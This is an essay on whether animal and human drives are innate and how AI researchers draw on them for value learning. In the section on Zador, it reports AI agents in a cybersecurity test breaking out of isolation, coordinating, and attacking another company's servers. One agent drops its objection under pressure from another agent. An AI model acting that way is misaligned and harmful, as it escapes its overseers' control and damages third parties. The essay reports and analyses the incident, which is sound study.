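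The difference in how monkeys learn about snakes and flowers appears only when they are learning about something unpleasant. Ohman and Mineka (2003) report in *The malicious serpent* that toy snakes and flowers worked equally well as signals for food, so the difference isn't simply due to monkeys noticing snakes more. These laboratory monkeys had never seen any of the objects before, which makes an evolved bias the most plausible explanation. It is unclear how broad the bias is. It also covers a crocodile, so it might be a readiness to fear reptiles, long bodies, or large mouths.

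Other experiences can weaken the fear or prevent it. *How observing others influences the subsequent acquisition of fear of bodily sensations* describes another study, in which monkeys first watched a calm monkey with snakes. When they later saw a frightened one, they acquired less fear or none. A monkey with calm companions may therefore never develop a fear that is supposedly part of its nature.

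Evidence from humans fits an early bias in attention better than an inborn fear. Babies of 8 to 14 months spot snakes faster than flowers, according to *Human Young Children as well as Adults Demonstrate 'Superior' Rapid Snake Detection*. In 2009 Judy DeLoache and Vanessa LoBue found that babies looked longer at films of snakes when they heard a frightened voice than when they heard a happy one, but showed no sign of fear. Many experiments have paired pictures with shocks in adults, and *Venomous snakes elicit stronger fear than nonvenomous ones* reports that several of them found stronger learned responses, measured by sweating, to snakes and spiders than to flowers and mushrooms. But adults have had decades to hear about snakes, so these experiments can't separate an evolved bias from a cultural one.

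People's fear of snakes also varies with experience. *Fear inoculation among snake experts* reports that among Igbo people in Nigeria, those who met snakes more often feared them less, while those who had been bitten were more likely to kill them. The first finding is only a correlation, and people who fear snakes presumably avoid them.

### Sex

Celia Moore found that the way male rats copulate depends on their mothers' care, even though copulation looks like a drive that nobody has to teach. A mother rat licks her pups' genital area, and she licks her sons more than her daughters because their urine smells different. In a study reported in 1984, Moore interfered with mothers' sense of smell so that they licked less. Their sons still mated as adults, but they took longer to ejaculate and waited longer before starting again. Moore and her colleagues later found that males who had been licked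 less had fewer of the spinal neurons that control muscles of the penis.

A pup gets no information about females or mating from being licked, so on most accounts males don't learn their sexual behaviour from it. Copulation is still unlearned, species-typical and obviously an adaptation. It is only partly canalized, because males that are licked less still copulate, but with different timing. Human mothers don't lick their babies, so this influence doesn't carry over to humans, and no one has done the equivalent experiment on human touch. Sexual desire is widespread in humans, though Anthony Bogaert reported in 2004 that about 1 per cent of a large British sample said they had never felt sexually attracted to anyone.

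More of the research on humans concerns whom people do not desire. In 1891 the Finnish anthropologist Edward Westermarck proposed that people who live closely together in early childhood become sexually indifferent to each other, or even averse. Natural selection could have favoured this because such children are usually siblings, and inbreeding harms offspring.

Israeli kibbutzim, communal settlements that used to raise unrelated children together in small groups, offered a natural test. In 1971 Joseph Shepher reported that of 2,769 marriages among people who had grown up on kibbutzim, only 14 were between people raised in the same group, and none of those couples had spent all of their first six years together.

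Whether fourteen marriages within the group is a low number depends on how many to expect. Suppose each person had eight peers of the opposite sex and chose at random from a pool of 400 possible partners. Two per cent of marriages, or about 55, would then fall within the group. If army service and travel widened the pool to 1,600, the expected number would be about 14, which is what Shepher found. Random choice is a low baseline, though, because people elsewhere often marry someone they grew up near.

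Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai raised a more direct objection in 2009. They interviewed people who had grown up in these groups. Few described any aversion, and many had been attracted to a peer. Shor and Simchai concluded that the closeness of the group discouraged affairs, which would mean the pattern came from a social rule rather than a loss of desire. Debra Lieberman and Thalma Lobel replied in 2012 with a survey in which people who had lived with a peer for longer reported more disgust at the thought of sex with that peer. Both studies rely on adults' reports of their feelings, some from decades earlier.

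The data from Taiwan are better because the marriages there went ahead. Some families adopted a baby girl and raised her to marry their son. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf, who eventually gathered the histories of more than 14,000 women, found that these marriages produced fewer children and ended in divorce more often than marriages between people who had met as adults. The effect was strongest when the girl was adopted before about age three.

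Critics suggested that families neglected adopted girls, or that couples resented a form of marriage with low prestige. Neglect might vary with the girl's age at adoption, since a girl who arrived earlier had more years of it, but low prestige would not obviously do so. Even so, Wolf's figures are the strongest human evidence for Westermarck's idea, and they don't depend on people admitting to attraction.

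If Westermarck was right, people share a rule, something like "lose interest in whoever you grew up with". Selection may well have favoured the rule, and nobody has to learn it. But a woman's indifference to a particular man would still come from her experience of growing up with him.

### Do babies prefer helpers?

In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom published what looked like evidence of a very early moral preference. Babies watched a wooden shape with eyes try to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. An experimenter then offered each baby both characters, and 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. If the six-month-olds had been choosing at random, all 12 would have picked the helper once in 4,096 tries. When the researchers replaced the climber with an object without eyes that didn't seem to be trying to do anything,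 the babies showed no preference.

Damian Scarf and colleagues pointed out in 2012 that the climber had bounced happily at the top of the hill after the helper's push. When they made the climber bounce at the bottom instead, after the hinderer's push, babies preferred the hinderer. Hamlin replied that the climber's eyes in Scarf's version did not point steadily uphill, so babies may not have understood what it wanted. In 2018, Francesco Margoni and Luca Surian combined the published and unpublished studies they could find. Across those studies, about two babies in three chose the kinder character.

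ManyBabies, a network of infant laboratories, then ran a much larger, preregistered test, with Hamlin on the team, and published the results in 2025. Thirty-seven laboratories tested 1,018 babies and got usable data from 567, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. When the character being helped was a climber, 49 per cent chose the helper, and when a lifeless object took the climber's place, 56 per cent chose the character that had pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance, and the margin of error on the first is about six points either way.

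That rules out a preference close to the original 26 out of 28 in this version of the task. The babies watched the scene on a screen instead of a live puppet show, which may have weakened the effect, and a preference could still exist in other tasks or at later ages. But the hill experiment, for years the standard evidence that moral preference is innate, no longer supports that claim. Even the original result wouldn't have shown that the preference is unlearned, because by six months a baby has already experienced people helping it.

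### Panksepp's seven systems

So far each drive has needed its own experiments. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp thought that a few inherited brain systems underlie most mammalian motivation, and some AI researchers have since borrowed his list of them. He wrote the systems' names in capitals to distinguish them from everyday emotions.

- SEEKING drives exploration and the eager pursuit of food, water and other rewards.
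- RAGE produces attack when something restrains or frustrates the animal.
- FEAR produces freezing and flight.
- LUST is sexual motivation.
- CARE is the motivation to look after young.
- PANIC, which he also called GRIEF, makes separated infants cry for their mothers.
- PLAY drives rough-and-tumble play.

Thirst and hunger aren't on it. Panksepp classed them as bodily feelings, which recruit SEEKING to get what the body needs.

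His main evidence came from stimulating animals' brains with electrodes placed well below the cortex. Current at one site makes a calm cat hiss and attack. At another, a weak current makes a rat freeze and a stronger one makes it run. Stimulation elsewhere makes young guinea pigs and chicks give the calls they make when separated from their mothers. The sites lie in similar places across mammals, and the responses need no training.

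Panksepp also thought the animals feel something. They press a lever to switch on current in the SEEKING system, and they work to switch off current in the RAGE and FEAR systems. Human patients have reported sudden anger or dread when surgeons stimulated comparable regions.

Other experiments tested animals that lacked certain brain tissue or experience, rather than stimulating the brain with current. Young rats still play if their cortex was removed shortly after birth. Panksepp also put a tuft of cat hair into a cage of playful laboratory rats that had never met a cat. They stopped playing, and played less for days afterwards. Unlike monkeys, which learn to fear snakes from other monkeys, rats thus seem to fear cats without being taught.

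These findings are good evidence that the systems are species-typical, and their similarity across mammals suggests that selection has preserved them. But stimulating an adult's brain with electrodes shows only that a circuit exists now, not how it developed, and Moore's work on rats shows that early care can change even the nerve cells behind an unlearned behaviour.

An older experiment raises doubts about how specific the circuits are. In 1968 Elliot Valenstein and colleagues stimulated the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, in rats that responded by eating. When they took the food away and kept stimulating, many of the rats began to drink or gnaw wood just as vigorously. Panksepp could take this as support for SEEKING, since one general urge might be directed at whatever is available. But then stimulation that makes a rat eat isn't evidence for an inborn hunger circuit at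 that spot, and a sceptic can ask whether stimulation is any better evidence for the other six systems.

### Barrett's objection

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who worked with Berent on people's beliefs about emotions, thinks nobody is born with fear, anger or sadness. In her view, a newborn can feel good or bad, and worked up or calm. The child then learns concepts such as "anger" from other people, largely through words, and the brain uses these concepts to make sense of what is happening in the body. She calls this the theory of constructed emotion.

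Barrett's argument starts from how much episodes of the same emotion vary. A frightened person may freeze, run, laugh or attack, and their heart may speed up or slow down. If fear had its own inborn circuit, episodes of fear should share something that other emotions lack. In 2012 Kristen Lindquist, Barrett and colleagues combined the results of many brain-imaging studies and found no region that was consistently active in one emotion and only in that one. In 2018 Erika Siegel, Barrett and others reached a similar conclusion about heart rate, sweating and other bodily changes, using about 200 studies.

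She also appeals to evidence from other cultures. Maria Gendron, Barrett and colleagues asked Himba people in Namibia to sort photographs of faces by feeling. They did not produce the six piles that many psychologists would have predicted, one for each of five supposedly basic emotions and one for neutral faces. This bears on whether people everywhere read faces alike, but it doesn't show that the Himba lack any of the emotions. Someone could feel fear exactly as an American does and still read a wide-eyed photograph differently.

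Barrett and her colleagues argued against Panksepp in 2007 that electrodes produce behaviour, not emotions. Freezing and fleeing depend on partly different circuits, and calling both FEAR is the scientist's decision. A patient known as SM illustrates the difficulty of grouping such responses under one label. Disease had destroyed her amygdala on both sides, and she handled snakes and walked through a haunted house without fear, yet she panicked when researchers had her breathe air rich in carbon dioxide. The amygdala, which most textbooks treat as the centre of fear, did not produce that panic.

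Panksepp argued convincingly that ordinary scanners blur together the small clusters of cells deep in the brain on which his systems depend. Failing to find a separate signal for anger in a scan is therefore weak evidence against a RAGE circuit. Other researchers have since trained computer programs to distinguish emotions by patterns of activity across the whole brain, with better than chance accuracy. Barrett answers that such a pattern is a statistical summary that needn't appear in any single episode of emotion, just as no family has the average 1.9 children. She is right about the statistics, but the programs' success still shows that emotions differ in the brain in some regular way, even if learned concepts cause the differences.

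Panksepp also replied that the two theories could coexist. He distinguished primary emotional processes from the learning built on them, and from the thoughts and words that adults add. He accepted that culture heavily shapes those thoughts and words. Barrett accepts that animals have inherited circuits for defending themselves. Much of the dispute is therefore about two different traits, a rat's readiness to attack when held down and a person's experience of being angry at an insult.

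Part of the disagreement is real, though. Panksepp held that each system produces a distinct feeling before any learning, and Barrett denies this. Rats' lever-pressing can't settle the matter, because an animal would also switch off a current that felt merely unpleasant. A better test would be whether an animal could learn to press one lever after RAGE stimulation and another after FEAR stimulation when both are equally unpleasant. If it could, that would count against Barrett, provided that the animal wasn't just responding to its own movements.

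### The drives scored

The table divides most of the drives into parts because the parts have different scores. Species-typicality scores refer to the species studied, and the last column gives the human evidence. The "Canalized" column is the least certain because hardly any of these experiments looked for an evolved mechanism that protects development.

| Trait | Canalized? | Species-typical? | Not learned? | Adaptation? | In humans |
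|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swallowing more when dehydrated (rats) | Unknown | Yes | Probably | Yes | The detector very probably carries over |
| Seeking water when dehydrated (rats) | Doubtful; needs early experience | Yes | No | Yes | Untested |
| Wanting salt when short of it (rats) | Partly; one day's drinking can alter it | Yes | Yes, though the cues are learned | Yes | Some striking cases, but patchy |
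| Fear of snakes (monkeys) | No; a calm companion can prevent it | Common | No | Probably | Common, but varies with experience |
| Readiness to learn that fear (monkeys) | Unknown | Probably | Probably | Probably | Babies notice snakes early |
| Copulation (male rats) | Partly; licking affects its timing | Yes | Yes, on most definitions | Yes | Desire is nearly universal; its development is untested |
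| Indifference to childhood companions (humans) | Unknown | Disputed | The rule, perhaps; its target, no | Plausible | Good evidence from Taiwan, disputed evidence from kibbutzim |
| Preference for helpers (human babies) | No evidence | Not shown | Unknown | Unknown | The large replication found no preference |
| Panksepp's seven systems (mammals) | Unknown | Yes, as circuits for behaviour | Largely, for the basic responses | Probably | Similar circuits; distinct inborn feelings are disputed |
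| Emotion categories such as "anger" (humans) | Unknown | Disputed | No, according to Barrett | Disputed | Depends on how far the categories follow inherited circuits |

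## How have AI researchers tried to derive human values from innate drives?

The designer of a household robot could use Panksepp's list of drives in two ways. The robot could have drives of its own, perhaps something like CARE, so that it wants to look after the family. Or it could have no such drives but expect people to have them, and use that expectation to work out what the family wants.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argued for the first project in 2025 when he said that developers should give advanced AI something like a mother's protective instincts towards people. The second project is a kind of value learning, in which an AI system infers what people value from what they do and say. Researchers often move between the two, because knowing how drives develop into human values could help with either.

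### Starting from mammals

*Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) makes the most explicit proposal for the second project. Sarma and Hay imagine a robot that cooks the family cat. The robot knows meat is nutritious but not that the family loves the cat, because its designers never thought to tell it. Sarma and Hay doubt that designers could foresee every such case, since human values are complex and often conflict. They follow the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that a machine should start uncertain about what people value and learn by observing their choices.

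One technique for this is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a numerical reward for certain results and gradually finds behaviour that earns more of it. In the inverse version, the program observes someone's behaviour and works out which rewards would explain it. Many different rewards could explain the same behaviour, so the program needs some idea beforehand of which are likely. In the Bayesian form of the method,

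P(v | b) ∝ P(b | v) × P(v)

where b is the behaviour, v is a hypothesis about what the person values, and ∝ means "is proportional to". P(v), the prior, is how likely the hypothesis seemed before the program saw the behaviour. P(b | v) is how likely a person with those values would be to behave that way. Sarma and Hay's proposal is about where to get the prior.

Sarma and Hay's "Mammalian Value Systems" divides human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. It takes the mammalian values from Jaak Panksepp's seven basic emotional systems. A funeral shows how the three parts might combine. The PANIC/GRIEF system would explain why losing a parent hurts. Cognition lets the mourners understand that the loss is permanent and plan a ceremony, and history explains why they wear black in one country and white in another.

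Sarma and Hay imagine an AI that starts with the mammalian part of human values and learns the rest. It would refine its model of human values by working through all the literature, films and online news that people have digitised, so it wouldn't need built-in rules for customs such as what to wear in mourning.

They expect a better prior to let an AI learn from fewer examples, and so make fewer harmful mistakes while learning. In an example with invented numbers, two robots see a father get up at night when his baby cries. He may want to comfort the baby, or he may only want quiet. Each night he does something that is twice as likely under the true explanation as under the false one. One robot starts with even odds, while the other has a mammalian prior and starts with odds of 9 to 1 that he wants to comfort the baby.

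| Robot's starting odds | Nights to reach 95% confidence if he wants to comfort the baby | Nights if he only wants quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 5 | 5 |
| 9 to 1 for comfort | 2 | 8 |

The robot takes three fewer nights if the mammalian prior is right about a person and three more if it is wrong, so the prior is worth having only if it is right about most of the people the robot will meet.

Sarma and Hay also hope that a shared mammalian core would make human disagreements easier to resolve. They describe two friends choosing a restaurant, one of whom wants Indian food and the other Italian. If the first mainly wants something spicy and the second mainly wants noodles, Thai food can satisfy both. Conflicts between cultures might similarly be between positions that rest on compatible values. Some probably are, but shared drives can also cause conflict. Two stags fighting over a mate have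 the same drives, and understanding those drives better wouldn't end the competition.

The paper's argument depends little on the word "innate", which Sarma and Hay use to contrast features of the human mind with the results of social history. In practice, they count a value as mammalian if it belongs to an emotional system that mammals share and that lies mostly below the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. This is a claim about typicality and ancestry, and it leaves open how much any one animal has to learn. The evidence for Panksepp's emotional systems is also stronger for shared behavioural circuits than for shared feelings.

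They sometimes shift from modelling people's drives to building an AI that has those drives. They describe desirable AI behaviour as "mammalian values merged with AI cognition", which sounds like an AI that has the drives itself. The difference matters most for RAGE and LUST. People have both, so a good model of people has to include them, but few families would want a robot with either.

Sarma and Hay suggest a way to test their idea. Researchers could apply inverse reinforcement learning to videos of people and, separately, to videos of other mammals, then compare the inferred goals. If the idea is right, the two sets of goals should have a common core.

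In a follow-up paper, Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, offered another way to divide up human values:

- reward systems that all mammals share, which are Panksepp's seven and perhaps curiosity and the learning of skills
- reward systems with specifically human elaborations, such as those behind storytelling, gift giving and belonging to a group
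- the products of human thought about values, which people mostly pass on through culture.

The second item adds the possibility that people find some things rewarding that other mammals don't. In the earlier version, anything distinctively human came from thinking or from history. If people do have such rewards, studying rats could never supply the whole prior.

Most of the 2018 paper is about simulating simple nervous systems, such as that of a nematode worm with 302 neurons, as test beds for AI. Its most useful suggestion is that researchers first agree on which studies matter most to value alignment and repeat them. Sarma and colleagues proposed this because they worried that many findings in psychology and biology don't replicate, as later happened with the hill experiment with babies. An AI whose prior came from the original study would have assumed that nearly all babies prefer helpers,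 but the much larger test found no preference.

Neither paper describes a working system or gives the prior in a form that a program could use. To write the prior in that form, someone would have to specify how likely a creature with a CARE system is to get up at three in the morning, and how drives lead to the things adults say they value, such as privacy or a good reputation.

### A learner and its rewards

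Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training and a research fellow at Astera, has worked for years on how built-in drives could lead to everything an adult wants. He divides the brain into two parts. The "Learning Subsystem", which includes the cortex and makes up about 96 per cent of the brain by his estimate, learns from scratch. The "Steering Subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that genes build. These circuits train the Learning Subsystem through rewards and punishments, such as pleasure at a sweet taste or pain from a burn.

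Byrnes calls the built-in part of this arrangement innate drives and contrasts them with desires the learner acquires, such as wanting to play the cello well. He therefore uses "innate" to mean, roughly, built by genes as part of the reward circuitry rather than learned from scratch. An innate drive in this sense could still vary from person to person.

The Steering Subsystem can also reward plans. If someone imagines walking to a bakery, the learner predicts the taste of a bun, and the Steering Subsystem can reward the thought before the person has left the house. Byrnes illustrates this with the salt-starved rats that rushed to the salt lever. On his account, the sight of the lever made the learner predict the taste of salt, and a built-in circuit that detects salt shortage rewarded that prediction, so genes had to supply the circuit but not any knowledge of levers.

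That experiment is good evidence for this kind of division of labour, at least for salt. But taste signals travel through particular nerves, and people have no receptor for many of the things they care about most, such as a friend's happiness.

### Can genes make anyone fear death?

Alex Turner, then a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, turned this difficulty into a general argument in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). The paper begins with engineers who want an AI to value trees. They expect it to learn a concept of a tree during training, but they can't know in advance which of its millions of internal connections will carry that concept. So they can't write code beforehand that finds the concept and attaches a reward to it.

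Turner thinks genes face the same obstacle. The cortex probably starts out with more or less random connections, and a child's concept of death forms there gradually, in a place nobody could predict. Even the region that handles language varies from one person to another. Genes therefore can't build a circuit that fires only when a person thinks about death. The same goes for thoughts about one's family, other people's status, cheating on a partner, or being scammed.

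The senses are an exception, because the nerve cells that carry signals from the eye are in a predictable place. Turner accepts that genes could connect a detector for cute faces to those cells and make the detector trigger a reward. He concludes that genes supply fairly simple machinery, including the general layout of the brain, its learning methods and some rewards tied to the senses, and that complex values develop from this machinery and a person's experience.

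Turner considers whether concepts form in predictable places relative to one another. Perhaps cells that detect edges always lead to cells that detect shapes, and those to cells that represent people, so a circuit could locate the "person" cells at a fixed distance from the "edge" cells. But he argues that the brains of people born blind are organised very differently, so such a circuit would locate the wrong cells. Yet blind people care about others as much as anyone does, so either the circuit doesn't exist or it isn't the reason people care. This argument is persuasive against detectors that depend on location, but genes might pick out a concept in some other way.

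One commenter on the essay suggested that genes could roughly encode a handful of examples of a concept and attach a reward to whichever cells in the mature brain respond to them most strongly. For death, the examples might include what follows serious illness, or what makes a lion stop being dangerous. Turner agreed that this was possible but thought such schemes usually fail in practice. He first put the chance that evolution had found such a workaround for thoughts about other people at less than 4 per cent. After talking to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he put the chance that genes reach "several interesting mental events" at 8 per cent, and later lowered it to 3 per cent.

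He said he made the last change partly because of Lehrman's critique of Lorenz, particularly the claim that a chick's pecking grows out of its movements in the egg. This is a poor reason, partly because, as Lorenz replied, such movements can't teach a chick what is edible. The example also hardly bears on whether genes can find a learned concept, since a chick could recognise grain by sight, and Turner already allows for recognition through the senses.

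Another commenter argued that the essay had overlooked the body. Animals regulated their heartbeat, hunger and stress long before any of them had a cortex. When the cortex evolved, it learned to predict these bodily states along with everything else. The thought of an armed stranger can therefore set off the old fear circuits, even though no gene contains a description of one. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that it works for abstract concepts.

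Fear of death may not need a special circuit. One participant in the discussion pointed out that people who want anything have a reason to stay alive, since they can't get it if they are dead. A child who fears pain and loves her parents could work out for herself that dying would be bad.

### What "directly specified" leaves out

Turner seldom uses the word "innate". He says "directly specified" instead, which is narrower than most senses of "innate". Genes directly specify a bias if they lay down a circuit that will fire in the relevant situations and influence the person's decision. Turner calls a bias indirectly specified if it reliably develops because everyone has the same learning machinery and similar experiences. His example is the cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges, which he thinks people develop because edge detection is useful to anyone who learns to see.

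Fear of death could therefore be universal, highly invariant and perhaps an adaptation without being directly specified. Turner's argument would count only against one account of how the fear develops, not against any of those claims.

A commenter objected that "directly specified" was too vague and proposed a mathematical replacement. Let f be a function that takes a genome and an environment and gives a brain, and let h pick out some feature of that brain, such as how much its owner fears death:

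fear of death = h(f(g, e))

Researchers could then ask whether it is easier to change the fear by changing the genome g or the environment e. This is essentially a reaction norm for brains, with the genome allowed to vary too. It would be clearer to measure, but it wouldn't answer Turner's question, which is whether the fear comes from a dedicated circuit or from what people inevitably learn. Two people could differ in this way and still fear death to the same degree in every environment, so the function would be the same for both.

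The same distinction answers much of the objection from behaviour genetics. Turner and his colleague Quintin Pope developed the genome argument into "shard theory", which holds that human values develop from simple built-in rewards and experience. *The heritability of human values* (2022) criticises that theory on the grounds that genetic differences between people help to explain differences in their values. But learned traits can be heritable too. If some people's genes made friendly faces more rewarding to them, they might spend more time with others and come to value community more, without having any gene that refers to community. Heritability does show, though, that theories of value learning can't assume everyone starts from the same place.

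### How a crude detector could teach the brain about people

Byrnes described the same obstacle a few months before Turner, as a case of the symbol grounding problem, the problem of how a symbol or signal comes to refer to something in the world. Turner's essay acknowledges the connection. In his reply, Byrnes mainly proposes a way around the obstacle. He agrees that genes can't locate a learned concept, but thinks a crude built-in detector can train part of the learner to find it.

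The most detailed version, a sketch that he published in 2024, has four steps.

1. The Steering Subsystem contains rough detectors for other people, which respond to things like faces and human voices.
2. Whenever these detectors fire, they train a predictor in the learner. In time the predictor also responds when someone merely thinks about another person.
3. Imagining another person's pain briefly activates some of the same signals as one's own pain.
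4. A built-in circuit receives the signals for "thinking about a person" and "pain" together. It makes the thought unpleasant if the other person is a friend, and pleasant if they are an enemy.

The same circuit would produce both compassion and spite. In 2025 Byrnes extended the idea to people's thoughts about how others feel about them. If imagining others' approval is rewarding, that could explain pride, status-seeking and much of people's willingness to follow social norms.

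Westermarck proposed that people become sexually indifferent to those they grew up with, as we would expect if genes can respond to early familiarity but not to the concept of a sibling. Imprinting can go wrong in a similar way, since a chick may follow a person or a toy that it sees at the right age. Turner and Pope accept such cases because the built-in part always responds to something the senses can detect.

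So Byrnes and Turner disagree less than their language suggests, because in Turner's terms, Byrnes's circuit for compassion specifies concern for others indirectly. They differ more in emphasis, with Byrnes expecting a good deal of specialised social circuitry and Turner stressing how simple the inherited machinery could be. The circuit for compassion remains hypothetical. The explanation depends mostly on its third step, which would have to work even when the imagined person's feelings are quite different from one's own.

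In the 2025 edition of *My AGI safety research*, his yearly review, Byrnes reported huge progress on drives such as compassion and norm-following. He then tried to apply this work to AI, which he compared to wading through mud. The difficulty is understandable, because a circuit that makes people kind to friends and cruel to enemies shouldn't be copied into a machine unchanged. A designer would have to decide which parts to keep, a decision that can't be made from the neuroscience.

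In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2026) believes that human intelligence depends on one large, fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex, and that this algorithm is different from, and more powerful than, the large language models behind today's chatbots. Developers who reproduced it would have to choose its rewards, so his research is mostly about the first project, giving an AI drives of its own. His account of how people acquire their values would still be useful for the second, because it could help a value-learning system distinguish the parts of a person's values to expect in everyone from those that depend on that person's life.

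### Knowing and caring

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador also looks to the brain for a way to control AI. His essay *What AI can learn from hunger* (The Transmitter, 2026) starts with an incident at OpenAI that July. About 1,200 AI agents taking a cybersecurity test were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they broke out and began to communicate. Roughly 700 joined a several-day attack on the servers of another company, Hugging Face. One agent wrote that they should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, but it dropped the objection and went back to work when another urged it to continue.

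Zador distinguishes knowing from caring. A system knows that an action is harmful when it represents that fact internally, and it cares when that fact changes what it does. He thinks the agents knew but didn't care. In animals, by contrast, a small set of drives such as hunger keeps control over a much larger system for thinking. He proposes that AI safety researchers learn from this arrangement.

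The distinction is useful, though caring in this sense comes in degrees. The agent's knowledge did briefly change its behaviour, because the agent raised an objection, and a few agents walked away from the attack. Most of them lacked a concern strong enough to persist under pressure. Hunger is a good model of persistence, since nobody can be talked out of being hungry. But hunger doesn't control everything a person does. People fast for religious or political reasons, and some hunger strikers have starved to death.

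The key feature of the wants Zador describes is that they stay in control. He had explained what he means by "innate" in a 2019 paper, where he argued that genes encode most animal behaviour by laying down highly structured connections in the brain before the animal has learned anything. He also calculated that genes can't list those connections one by one. A human brain has roughly 10¹⁴ connections, and identifying the target of each takes about 37 bits, since there are about 10¹¹ neurons to choose from, so the full list would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters at two bits each, or 6 × 10⁹ bits, which is about 600,000 times too few.

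Zador concluded that genes must encode compact rules for wiring the brain. Short rules can produce elaborate results, such as a spider's web, so we can't work out from his calculation how much of human motivation is learned, though Turner might take the same figures as support for his view that the inherited machinery is simple. Zador and Byrnes disagree on other grounds about how much is learned. Zador expects inherited structure throughout the brain, including the cortex, while Byrnes expects the cortex to start nearly empty.

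### Values from text

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen starts further back than any of them, with the first living cells. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) defines values as systematic preferences. An organism has to keep repairing itself and taking in resources, or it dies. Natural selection has therefore given organisms internal mechanisms that reject bad options before they prove fatal. A bitter taste, for example, can make an animal spit out a berry before it is poisoned. Heylighen uses the psychologist Donald Campbell's term "vicarious selectors" for such mechanisms, because they stand in for natural selection.

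His selectors include pain, taste, hormones and the immune system, and in people also learned associations, beliefs and social norms. He calls the resulting values "inherent" because they serve the organism's own survival, growth and reproduction, and because they belong to a system that evolution built. Inherent values can be learned, since some of the selectors are learned. His use of "inherent" is closest to the idea of an adaptation.

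Heylighen doubts that anybody could write these values down, because they are too numerous, people are unaware of most of them, and they conflict. Even with a list of 24 criteria for choosing a product, nobody could say exactly how much weight to give each. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to reduce human values to seven drives, but Sarma and Hay can reply that they want only a starting point and that the AI would learn the rest by observation.

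Language models are instead trained to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of human writing, and Heylighen argues that they absorb the writers' values in the process. Given the prompt "Killing innocent people is", a model will very probably continue with "wrong" or "evil", because that is how people write. Developers then adjust the model by rewarding answers that human raters like. Heylighen says that such a model has "acquired preferences" but no inherent values, since nothing it does keeps it alive.

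He concludes from this that a language model won't want to dominate people or pursue a goal by monstrous means. A 500-word answer, with 10,000 words to choose from at each step, could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. No system could evaluate them all, so a model has to go straight to plausible continuations. He thinks human values do much of that filtering, so the idea of using human flesh would never come up if a model were asked to maximise paperclip production.

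The argument shows that an intelligent system needs some way to ignore irrelevant options, but not that the remaining options will be good. A skilled burglar ignores almost everything he could do in a house and goes straight to the jewellery. Human writing also contains plenty of crime, and developers now train models to complete tasks as well as to predict text. The agents in Zador's essay could state the relevant moral rule, and yet most of those that joined the attack carried on with it. They had absorbed knowledge of human values from text, as Zador describes, but cared little about those values.

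For the second project, though, an AI mainly needs to learn from its training what people value. In 2016 Sarma and Hay imagined an AI that began with mammalian drives and then read everything people had written. Language models have since been trained on much of that writing, without starting from such drives. A household robot that used one would already predict that a father will comfort his crying baby and that a family would object to having its cat cooked. A list of drives would be worth adding only if it improved on these predictions. It might do so where writing is a poor guide to what people want, for instance with babies, who can't write, or with motives such as envy that people tend not to admit.

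## Which sense of "innate" would such an AI need?

Whether a list of innate drives would help an AI depends on how the AI uses it. For example, Panksepp's PANIC/GRIEF system, which makes separated infants cry for their mothers, suggests that upset people want company. An AI assistant that looks after hospital patients could use that suggestion in four ways.

| What the assistant does | What has to be true |
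|---|---|
| Guesses that a patient it has never met wants company | Most people like this patient want company when they are upset |
| Tells two quarrelling relatives that they want the same thing | Both of them do want it |
| Predicts whether patients will still want visitors once machines can keep them company | The desire persists in those conditions |
| Treats the desire as something it ought to satisfy | The desire deserves respect |

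The first use requires typicality, the second universality, and the third invariance over the new conditions. None of the innateness-related properties is enough for the fourth.

### A starting guess about a stranger

If nine in ten patients want company, the assistant's first guess can be that the next one probably does too, whether people are born with the desire or pick it up from their mothers. It can equally well assume that a stranger believes water is wet.

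It does matter how confidently the assistant guesses. Let *p* be the proportion of patients who want company. The assistant doesn't know *p*, so it needs a probability distribution over the possible values. A common choice is the Beta distribution, which has two parameters, *a* and *b*. Once the assistant has met *n* patients, *k* of whom wanted company, it puts the chance that the next one will at

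(a + k) / (a + b + n)

An assistant that treats the desire as universal might start from Beta(18, 2), as though it had already met 20 people, 18 of whom wanted company. An assistant with no opinion would start from Beta(1, 1), which makes every value of *p* equally likely. Suppose four of the first ten patients want company. The first assistant's estimate falls to 22/30, or 0.73, and the second's to 5/12, or 0.42. The table shows what happens if the 40 per cent rate continues.

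| Patients met | Starts from Beta(18, 2) | Starts from Beta(1, 1) | 90% sure of Beta(18, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| 40 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 80 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The first assistant needs more than 80 observations before its estimate drops below one half. If it phones a relative whenever the estimate is above one half, it will phone on behalf of each of the first 80 patients, and 48 of them would rather it hadn't. (It could also just ask them.)

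A starting estimate of 0.90 does little harm unless the assistant gives it the weight of 20 observations. The last column shows an assistant that leaves a 10 per cent chance that Beta(1, 1) was the better starting point. If four of the first ten patients want company, that result is about 43 times as likely under Beta(1, 1) as under Beta(18, 2), so this assistant soon stops relying on the list. If the list is right, the doubt makes almost no difference to its estimate. When nine of the first ten patients want company, it estimates 0.90, the same as the first assistant, while the assistant with no opinion has only reached 0.83.

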